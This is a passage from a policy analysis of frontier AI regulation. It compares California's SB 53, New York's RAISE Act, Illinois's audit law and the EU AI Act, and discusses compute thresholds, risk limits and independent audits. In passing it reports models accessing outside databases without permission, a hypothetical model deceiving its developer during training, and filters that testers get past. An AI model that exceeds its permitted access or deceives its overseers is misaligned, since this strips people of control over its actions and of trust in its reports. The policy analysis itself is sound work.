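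Companies' influence over the tests is more worrying. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would develop its methods with the firms it evaluates. Khan warns that an agency that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party, which here would be a frontier company. Khan would require the agency to consult the public and give reasons when it changes a binding requirement. That takes time, but it would let outsiders object if the agency moved a threshold to just above a company's latest score.

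The evidence on whether government testers are independent is mixed. AISI published an unflattering result about GPT-6 Astra while it depended on voluntary access to models. An agency captured by industry would have been reluctant to do that. But outsiders cannot know how many results testers chose not to publish. In the United States, the documented interference has come from politicians. The White House removed a director of the testing agency partly because of his links to a company it disliked, and the administration stopped the agency from publishing. A law that protected testers only from industry would not have prevented either.

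The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard in the government's classified hacking test and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and work for the military, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for funding. They would still need access to the models, and would have to recruit from the small group of people that CAISI and the companies are competing for.

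## Laws that make companies publish and follow their own safety plans

A government that is short of testers can require large developers to write their own safety frameworks and publish them or file them with an agency, then penalise developers that don't follow them. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of this kind, and the European Union combines this approach with more demanding duties.

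These laws correct the most obvious fault of the White House promises, the lack of a penalty for breaking them, but they still let each company decide what to promise. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists four elements that such laws tend to share: a safety framework, public disclosure of it, an assessment of the model's dangerous abilities, and measures to reduce the risk. The important difference is that the American laws mostly require a company to describe its risk-reduction measures, while the European one requires it to take them.

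### California's SB 53

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which, as Lawfare recounts, would have required outside audits, a way to shut models down, and liability for catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, they recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The legislature tried to carry out their advice with SB 53. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as "much narrower" than SB 1047. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

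The main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have revenue above $500 million a year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text, under which such a company must:

1. Publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. These include how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does then, whether it uses outside testers, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of internal use.
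2. Publish a report with each new model, no later than the release, that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results.
3. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses.
4. Review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification.

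The company must also report serious incidents and may not retaliate against staff who disclose dangers. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

The framework only has to describe how the company "approaches" matters such as the use of outside testers, so a company that uses none can apparently say so.

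Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and removed the internal-use assessments from the public disclosures, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The attorney general might count several violations in one case, and a lawsuit would be embarrassing, but the fine alone would not persuade a company of that size to delay a model by a week.

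The public will see little of what the state receives, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly account of the incidents it has reviewed, but without naming the companies.

### What New York and Illinois changed

New York nearly enacted a different kind of law. The RAISE Act, as first passed by the legislature, would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after the legislature agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that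 replaced the original text with one that copies much of California's law word for word. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs in three other ways. It requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, which is slightly more demanding than describing how it approaches one. The company needs the state's agreement to choose its own schedule for internal-use summaries. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

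New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law. Large developers fund the office, which can write rules, including ones that require more reporting. California dropped a similar power from its bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that earlier drafts let the attorney general update the law's definitions, but the final version has another department send recommendations to the legislature.

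New York bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the office's costs. This resembles licensing, but the statement contains names, addresses, owners and contact details, not evidence that the model is safe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits. Under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law. It must then publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. New York's bill originally required audits, but legislators removed the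 requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the shared template "has effectively become a national standard". OpenAI has endorsed this result, calling it "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Its support may mean that the rules are sensible, or that they require little beyond what OpenAI was already doing. All three laws let a company meet some state duties by following an equivalent federal rule, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. In the California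 and New York laws, this applies only to incident reports, so a federal reporting rule would not excuse a company from publishing its framework.

### The European Union's duties and code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies and treats a company's safety plan as a way to meet them. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American figure. Since 2 August 2025, the makers of these models have had to test them, including by attacking them, and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Makers of models already on sale by that date have until August 2027 to comply.

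The act does not explain how much testing or mitigation is enough. For guidance, companies can follow a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate to the AI Office in some other way that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

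Under that chapter, a company writes a framework and applies it to each model. It identifies the systemic risks the model might pose, always considering four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. It tests for these risks, adds safeguards, and compares the remaining risk with limits that it set and justified beforehand. If the risk exceeds those limits, the company may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk. It gives the AI Office its framework and a report on each model, but has to publish only summaries, and only where they help to manage the risk. Officials can therefore see more of a company's reasoning in Europe than in California, though the public may see less.

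The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with revenue of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission has been able to use this power since August 2026, and the AI Office took the first step later that month by sending formal requests for information.

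The EU's 2026 amendments to the act came from a November 2025 Commission proposal, mainly meant to postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. The proposal did not change the Article 55 duties, and the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on the original date.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later | 2 August 2025; Commission's powers a year later |
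| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
| Who can seek or impose the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Commission |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
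| Outside check on the company | None required | None required | Yearly audit of compliance | AI Office can demand documents and access |
| Duty to reduce risk | Only as the company's plan provides | Only as the company's plan provides | Only as the company's plan provides | Yes |

### A weak plan, perfectly followed

The last row of the table matters most when a company follows a bad plan. Consider again the imagined company whose model helps novices with virology once someone gets past its filters. Suppose its framework has two employees question each new model about weapons for one afternoon and, if anything worries them, lets the chief executive decide whether to release it. The plan includes no outside testers. The two employees test the model as planned, and one of them gets past the filters. They tell the chief executive, who releases the model on the planned day. The company then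 publishes an accurate summary of what happened.

A company whose safety plan commits only two employees for an afternoon has probably broken no law in California. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group, goes further and argues that a company could lawfully declare that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks. That may be a slight exaggeration, because SB 53 defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" these risks, and an attorney general could argue that a page announcing the absence of any protocols is not a framework. The two-employee plan is weak, but it is still a protocol. The legislature's findings say that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but findings impose no duties, and the rest of the law doesn't require due care.

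The attorney general could have sued if the company had instead lied and announced that its filters were robust, because that would have been a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

New York's law would make the company describe its afternoon of questioning in more detail, and the state's new office could demand further information. The release would still be legal, though it would probably have violated the original RAISE Act, which required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

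In Illinois, an auditor would check the company from 2028 and find that it had done what it promised, and the company would publish a favourable report. Some readers would take the report as evidence that the model was safe, which would be worse than having no audit.

The company would probably have broken only the EU's law, assuming it offered the model in Europe. Article 55 requires it to mitigate the risk, and filters that fail in an afternoon are hard to describe as mitigation. The company might reply that the remaining risk was below its own limit, since the code of practice lets each signatory set one. It would then have to justify that limit to the AI Office, which could reject the argument and order a fix. But someone in the office's small evaluation unit would first have to read the file and notice the problem.

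### The case against disclosure without a standard

Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, observes that California's law sets no safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that a company could discover a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use and have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it.

A company can also escape an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new framework. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change, so it might change a threshold, release the model two days later and not explain the change until the following month. The attorney general could answer that the published version binds the company until a new one replaces it, but the law is unclear on this point. A good justification would at least draw attention to the change, but Zhu found that companies' accounts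 of earlier revisions left most material changes unclear.

Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less and to use vaguer terms. A company that commits to 100 hours of attacks on its safeguards breaks the law if it stops after 90, but if it had committed only to "appropriate" testing, it would have a decent defence even if it stopped after two. xAI dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty in 2026, the year SB 53 took effect. Nobody has shown that the law was the reason, and most of the trend towards vaguer frameworks may have other causes.

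The laws are vague in places. SB 53 requires companies to review their safeguards before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but does not define how much use that is. Duties also depend on whether a change is "material" or a model has been "substantially modified", and the company is the first to judge this. Europe has the same problem. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software.

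Officials would also struggle to catch a company that ignored its plan. California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In the published plan, a company may redact trade secrets, security details and anything that would endanger public safety or national security if released. It must keep the full text for five years, but SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services a right to inspect it. The attorney general could presumably get the text during an investigation, if something prompted one.

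Illinois's audits should help with this last problem, because an auditor with access to internal records can find out whether the company did the 100 hours of testing it promised. An auditor can't do much if the company's plan never promised any testing.

### The defence of disclosure

Supporters of SB 53 do not usually claim it is a complete system. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the strategy as starting with "structured transparency" and using the resulting evidence to design later rules, without freezing a technology that many consider valuable. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. AEI is a conservative think tank, unlike Brookings, so support for this kind of law crosses some political lines.

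The evidence they hope for was hard to get before SB 53. Wang and colleagues, for instance, could not tell whether most companies protected their weights badly or had published nothing about it. The law now requires the largest developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights. They can redact the details, but they have to explain why.

Disclosure can also shame a company with a weak plan. The imagined company's framework would look ridiculous beside a competitor's, and its customers, insurers and employees could all read it, though they might not act on it. A business buying a chatbot for its help desk has little reason to care what the framework says about virology, and most of the people an epidemic would harm are not customers. Shame probably works best on companies that already want a reputation for safety, rather than on those that most need the pressure.

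The ban on false statements is a more dependable benefit. Companies' claims about safety used to be little more than advertising, but in California they now carry some legal risk, and an employee who knows that a claim is false has a place to report it. The state can enforce the ban without running its own tests or deciding how safe a model should be, but only if someone discovers that a statement is false.

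The remaining argument for disclosure laws is that they leave room for better methods. If California had written a particular virology test into law in 2025, developers might now be training models to pass an outdated test. Under SB 53, they can adopt a better one as soon as it exists. But a law can set a standard without naming a test. The original RAISE Act required only that safeguards be reasonable, which Hochul criticized as too vague for companies to tell what they had to do.

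Legislators who want a standard therefore have to choose between a precise one, which goes out of date, and a general one, which leaves companies unsure what it requires. SB 53 has neither problem because it sets no standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants an agency to set standards through a formal process, drawing on the best of what companies already do, and revise them as the technology changes. That would help, but the standards could still go out of date if the agency lacked the staff to keep up. The group's case is strongest for a federal law, because Congress might leave a poor definition in place for a decade, whereas California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and could amend SB 53 fairly easily.

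### California's first year

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published in November with Scott Singer as lead writer, is the fullest study of how California is implementing its law. It finds that risks that seemed hypothetical when SB 53 passed have become "serious, documented concerns". Models have since exploited previously unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without permission. The writers expect such incidents to become more frequent and more damaging.

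They defend SB 53 as a "critical first step" and argue that California's choices now will shape its management of AI risk for years. The state must decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and which incident reports deserve attention first. The decision about detail bears directly on the weak plan. If officials accept a few general paragraphs on each of the ten subjects, other companies will write equally general ones. Readers can at least see when a company has set itself an easy task if officials insist on named tests and thresholds. But SB 53 gives officials little basis for insisting, because it lacks the phrase "in detail" that appears in New York's law.

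Ziosi and colleagues also recommend that California build up the organisations able to evaluate models, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that does AI research without people. These recommendations overlap heavily with the critics' complaints. SB 53 could easily be both a sound beginning and an inadequate law, and the two sides disagree mostly about which description to use.

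The study is more generous than the statute deserves on one point. It describes the approach as giving government bodies the power to verify what companies claim. SB 53 has officials review incident reports and lets the attorney general sue, but it gives no agency the right to test a model or to send in an inspector. The law so far contains much more trust than verification. (Some of the people behind the study have since taken jobs that give them an interest in the subject. One writer is now at Anthropic and another at the Office of Emergency Services, while Dean Ball, who advised on it, is at OpenAI.)

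California's government seems to have accepted much of the criticism. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Newsom as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises recommendations his administration published on 18 November 2026. Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards for AI companies, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and be able to order a shutdown in an emergency. Newsom also accused President Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse" by leaving regulation to the companies. SB 53 itself lets companies write their own safety rules, although it requires them to publish those rules.

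None of this is law yet. Moses notes that a new California law usually takes effect the January after it passes, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to make it urgent. If the legislature passed standards in 2027, they would normally take effect in January 2028, two years after SB 53 did.

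## Which developers a law should cover and how much risk it should allow

If California adopts the baseline safety standards that Newsom's administration recommends, legislators will have to decide which developers must meet them and how much risk may remain. Existing laws mostly choose which developers to cover by the number of calculations used to train their models, and let the companies decide how much risk is acceptable.

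### Counting the calculations used in training

Engineers use the formula C ≈ 6ND to estimate how much computation it takes to train a model. C is the number of calculations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model), and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training text. For each token, the computer does about two calculations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N counts only the parameters used.

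Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This is above 10^25, so the EU's AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, but it is only about a third of SB 53's threshold of 10^26. The formula covers pre-training, whereas SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as the Carnegie Endowment explains. If that later work made up 20% of the total, the company would have used 4.5 × 10^25 calculations, still less than half of SB 53's threshold.

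The main advantage of this trigger is that a company knows roughly how large a training run will be before it starts. No one can test a model's abilities that early, because it does not exist yet. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call training compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk" but recommend it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

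### Why a compute threshold goes out of date

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 10^26 calculations to train today would take 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. At the fastest, it would take 1.7 × 10^24 next year. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but eventually developers could train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

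Developers can also build on models that others have trained. A start-up that distils a leading model, by training its own model on the leading model's answers, may get similar abilities without coming near the threshold. Fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the computing power of pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

A model can also become more capable after training if its user lets it reason for longer or make many attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that an ability requiring 10^26 training calculations in a model that answers immediately may require only 10^24 in a model used this way. None of the existing compute thresholds it compares imposes duties based on the computing power used when a model runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's small o3-mini model, which matched the full-size o1 in mathematics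 and programming a few months later, although it had probably used fewer than 10^26 calculations.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests using a weighted sum of the logarithm of training compute and the logarithm of the compute used to answer. This would capture the trade-off between the two, but someone would have to choose the weights, and a developer can't know before release how long its customers will let the model work.

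The same threshold can also cover too many models. As training runs grow, models well behind the frontier will pass 10^26 operations. Critics of SB 1047 raised this problem in 2024, and legislators responded by adding a minimum training cost of $100 million.

How to count the computing power used in training is also open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a company should include failed training runs, or the computing power it used to generate artificial training data. If a model learns continuously, all of its use might count as training. States could answer these questions differently, so New York's law might cover a model that California's does not.

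*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Hooker's view that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". That seems right if regulators use a threshold to decide whether a model is safe, but too harsh if they use it to decide whom to examine. The EU's AI Act already allows for some error. A company whose model passes 10^25 FLOP of training compute can argue that it does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing such risk.

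### Triggers based on abilities or uses

A law could instead apply to models that have shown a dangerous ability, as Executive Order 14409 does with its classified hacking test. This is closer to what legislators care about. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a company would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring it under the law. Abilities also emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Their objection is much weaker if every developer above a certain size has to run the tests, and the results determine only which safeguards it needs.

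Laws triggered by how AI is used can cover a surprisingly wide range of activities. HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments when AI affected people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer might have had to write an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. Yet the bill would have done little about a model that deceived its developer during training.

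### Regulating the company as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies based on how much they spend. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company would be accountable for all its risky activities, not only for particular models.

Supporters of regulating AI developers rather than individual models argue that some dangers do not come from any one model, such as an employee who sabotages the company's safety systems or a stolen training method that lets a foreign government build its own model. Models could also be dangerous in combination. A developer might have a powerful agent that knows nothing about making pathogens and a weaker model that knows how to make them. Regulators would also not have to define a "new" model, which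 is difficult when developers constantly adjust and combine old ones. A covered company could report at regular intervals and before any major decision.

Their main comparison is with banks and drug companies. Nothing a drug maker does after shipping a drug will normally make it more dangerous, so regulators can approve one product at a time. A bank can make a safe product risky overnight by managing itself badly, so regulators supervise the bank itself. An AI service that its developer changes every few weeks is more like the bank's product.

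Laws usually use both company size and training compute to decide which developers they cover, as SB 53 does. Legislators had raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to satisfy opponents, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), Obernolte and Trahan's June discussion draft, uses SB 53's compute threshold and has two tiers, starting at revenues of $50 million and $500 million. The later FRONTIER Act also varies its requirements by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

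Revenue is a poor measure for this purpose, because a new lab can spend billions of its investors' money before it sells anything. The table applies three triggers to four invented developers, each offering a model in Europe and California that would help novices with dangerous virology.

| Developer | Training calculations | Revenue last year | Research spending last year | EU presumption of systemic risk | SB 53's main duties | $1 billion spending trigger |
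|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established lab | 3 × 10^26 | $50 billion | $20 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lab with the model calculated above | 3.6 × 10^25 | $800 million | $2 billion | Yes | No | Yes |
| New lab releasing its first model | 2 × 10^26 | None | $3 billion | Yes | No | Yes |
| Start-up with a distilled model | 10^24 | $5 million | $20 million | No | No | No |

SB 53's main duties apply only to developers that meet both thresholds. If meeting one were enough, the law would also cover the two labs in the middle. None of the three triggers would cover the start-up, and only a test of its model would reveal the danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier, and say they "do not have any very good answer" for that case.

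They are more confident that the law could prevent evasion. A company might divide its spending among subsidiaries, but the law already has ways to treat businesses under common control as one, and so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. This reply works less well for evasion that depends on how spending is counted. SB 27, a California bill introduced on 8 December 2026 to slow AI development, covers companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained a model with more than 10^25 calculations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors. But they warn that only spending on models above 10^25 counts towards the billion, so a company could avoid the law by doing its research with smaller models. It could also leave some of the research to start-ups that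 the law doesn't cover.

A sensible law would therefore use more than one trigger. A developer that spent heavily or did a large training run would have to test its models and report the results, and any further safeguards it needed would depend on those results. An agency could extend the law to a smaller developer whose model has a dangerous ability, and could update the spending and training thresholds without new legislation.

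### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Knowing what a model can do is not enough to decide whether its developer may release it. A capability threshold is based only on what the model can do, such as guide a novice through making a known virus. A risk threshold limits the probability of a given amount of harm. For example, it might forbid a release that raised the yearly chance of an attack killing 1,000 people by more than one in 100,000.

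The same capability can pose very different risks. A model with knowledge of virology is much less dangerous if only 50 vetted scientists can use it than if anyone can download it. Yet companies rely mostly on capability thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that companies use capability as a substitute for estimating the likelihood and severity of harm.

American laws have so far defined how severe a catastrophe must be, but not what probability of one is acceptable. SB 53 counts an event as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures over 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The House draft comes closer to setting an acceptable probability. Under it, a company's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

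That test could permit very large risks. If a company expected its model to bring $200 billion in benefits, with a 10% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, the model would pass because the expected loss is $100 billion. Most people would probably refuse that gamble, especially if the benefits went to the company's customers and the disaster struck everyone else.

### How aviation and nuclear regulators set limits

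Other industries do have numerical limits. Koessler and colleagues report that in American aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should not occur more than once in a billion flight-hours. In Britain's nuclear industry, a member of the public's yearly risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those limits, regulators commonly require companies to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

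Regulators set these limits in three main ways. Some look at risks that people already accept, such as driving. A few weigh costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied another industry or country. This has produced wide agreement on some limits, but for accidents that kill 1,000 people, they range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. The limits are partly political choices, and AI regulators could not simply borrow one. Britain's nuclear limit of one in 10,000 a year applies to the death of one person. The same chance of an epidemic that kills ten million people would mean 1,000 expected deaths a year.

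An aircraft maker can show that it meets a very strict limit because engineers have measured how often parts fail. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 flight-hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion flight-hours. Two filters on an AI model are not independent, because one trick may get past both, and attackers search for such tricks.

AI regulators also have few failures to count. If frontier models had been in use for a combined 100 years without a catastrophe, regulators could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 3% per model per year. Supporting a limit of one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 years of combined use without a catastrophe, and even then a new model might behave differently from the old ones. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) likewise says that the lack of past incidents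 and the difficulty of assessing rare, extreme events severely hinder reliable estimates.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that nobody can list everything that might go wrong with frontier AI. A drug regulator knows that a medicine might damage the liver and has to find out how often it does so at a given dose, but with frontier AI, some of the important events may be ones that no one has thought of.

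### Attempts to put numbers on AI risk

The most detailed recent attempt comes from Anterola, Matthew Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For each kind of cyberattack, they calculate the yearly damage with and without AI by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success. The difference is the harm that AI adds.

Suppose criminals make a million attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $50,000. The yearly harm is $500 million. If AI doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 1.5%, the harm becomes $1.5 billion, so AI has added $1 billion.

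Anterola and colleagues use a reference limit of $1 billion a year in added harm. They estimate that a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year if the public could use it online. To stay within the limit, the developer's safeguards would have to reduce harmful exposure to about 1.5% of its level under open public access.

These figures are, by the paper's own account, mostly informed guesses. They are based on an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they leave out AI's help to defenders. The result for public access would still be about $13.6 billion if cybercrime cost only $100 billion a year, and about $18 billion if better defences cancelled all the added harm from simple attacks such as phishing.

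The reference limit is less convincing. It comes from SB 53, which applies the $1 billion figure to damage from a single incident, but Anterola and colleagues compare it with a year's total of mostly small crimes. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, an increase of 0.2% would reach the limit, and few people would call that a catastrophe. The paper acknowledges the mismatch and treats the limit as a rough guide.

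The paper's practical proposal does not depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards if a model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In effect, one success within a fixed number of attempts and a fixed computing budget would be enough. No model managed this before 2026, but two released in April 2026 did. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two attempts out of ten, and Mythos Preview in three at first and six in a more recent evaluation. OpenAI's framework then required extra safeguards for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's had no hacking threshold, so it required none for Mythos Preview, although that model was the stronger attacker. This is good evidence for a common threshold. However, current frontier models have probably all passed this one, so the paper's higher levels, such as breaking into well-defended targets without human help, now matter more.

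For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too limited to support any number. They divide an attack into stages, such as planning, obtaining materials and spreading the agent, and multiply the chances of success at each. If a model raised the chance of good planning from 40% to 80% but the remaining stages together had a 1% chance of success, the attack's overall chance would rise only from 0.4% to 0.8%. Researchers have tested models' effect on planning much more than their effect on the later laboratory stages, where most of the uncertainty lies.

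Oxford's AI Governance Initiative (AIGI, 2025) suggests sorting models into tiers by expected harm, each with its own required precautions. Tiers need less exact estimates than a single limit, but a company whose model is near a boundary would still have a strong reason to argue for the lower tier.

A law that limits how much risk each model may add also needs to limit the total risk from all models. If every release could add 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of a biological attack, 30 releases could add 0.3 points, or roughly one extra attack every 330 years. A company that compared each model only with the one before could meet the per-model limit every time while the total risk kept rising.

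### Who should set the limit

Supporters of leaving this decision to elected governments argue that a company would otherwise accept danger on behalf of people who never agreed to it. Koessler and colleagues therefore call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds. CFG, a European think tank, finds that government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk for nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put the lack of such limits first among ten gaps in Britain's approach, and said that a government accountable to Parliament must make these decisions.

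Some companies accept much of this. In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), Microsoft asks governments to set safety standards and to consider putting the most dangerous abilities off-limits. European law still leaves signatories of the code of practice to set and justify their own limits. *Beyond Training* reports the researcher Carey's complaint that the AI Act lets private companies decide what counts as a risk.

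Technical experts can't settle the matter alone either. Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that supposedly objective measures of risk depend on human choices about what to name, measure and address. For instance, a limit on damage set in dollars gives more weight to damage in rich countries than in poor ones. An elected government can at least be made to defend such a choice in public, though it might still choose badly, for example by accepting more danger to stay ahead of China.

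Critics of numerical limits reply that a limit doesn't work as a rule if nobody can measure the risk. Suppose the law allowed a yearly risk of one in 100,000. A company's experts might estimate one in a million and outside critics one in 1,000, with no data to show who is right. The regulator would then have to choose which experts to believe, although the law appeared to have settled the question. Koessler and colleagues share this worry and warn that companies could exploit the uncertainty to produce the estimates they want.

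But a company that releases a model without a numerical limit has still accepted some level of risk, only without saying how much. Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, without letting an estimate decide a release by itself. American nuclear regulators use their safety goals in a similar way, to judge which general requirements power plants need. For AI, a government could proceed in four steps:

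1. The legislature states roughly how much risk it will tolerate, perhaps to the nearest factor of ten.
2. An agency works out how a model could cause that much harm.
3. It publishes the abilities that require extra safeguards, and how strong those safeguards must be.
4. It revises these requirements when incidents or new experiments show that they are too weak or too strict.

Companies would then have to meet testable requirements. The number would still be useful, because outsiders could ask the agency why it thought its requirements kept the risk that low.

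The legislature would also have to decide whether a company must show that a model's risk is below the limit or the agency must show that it is above. When data are lacking, the first rule could keep a safe model off the market, and the second could allow a dangerous one to be sold.

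## Independent checks on companies' safety claims

Whether a company has to show that its model is safe or an agency has to show that it isn't, most of the evidence starts inside the company. Independent verification means that a body the company does not control checks the company's claims. A company can control a checker in several ways, so four questions are worth asking about any arrangement:

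- Who chooses the checker?
- Who pays?
- Who decides what the checker may see?
- Who can stop the checker from publishing?

An audit can fail even when the auditor is honest. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor may lose next year's work by reporting serious problems. If the company controls access, it can steer the auditor towards flattering evidence. If it controls publication, even a good audit may not help anyone outside the company.

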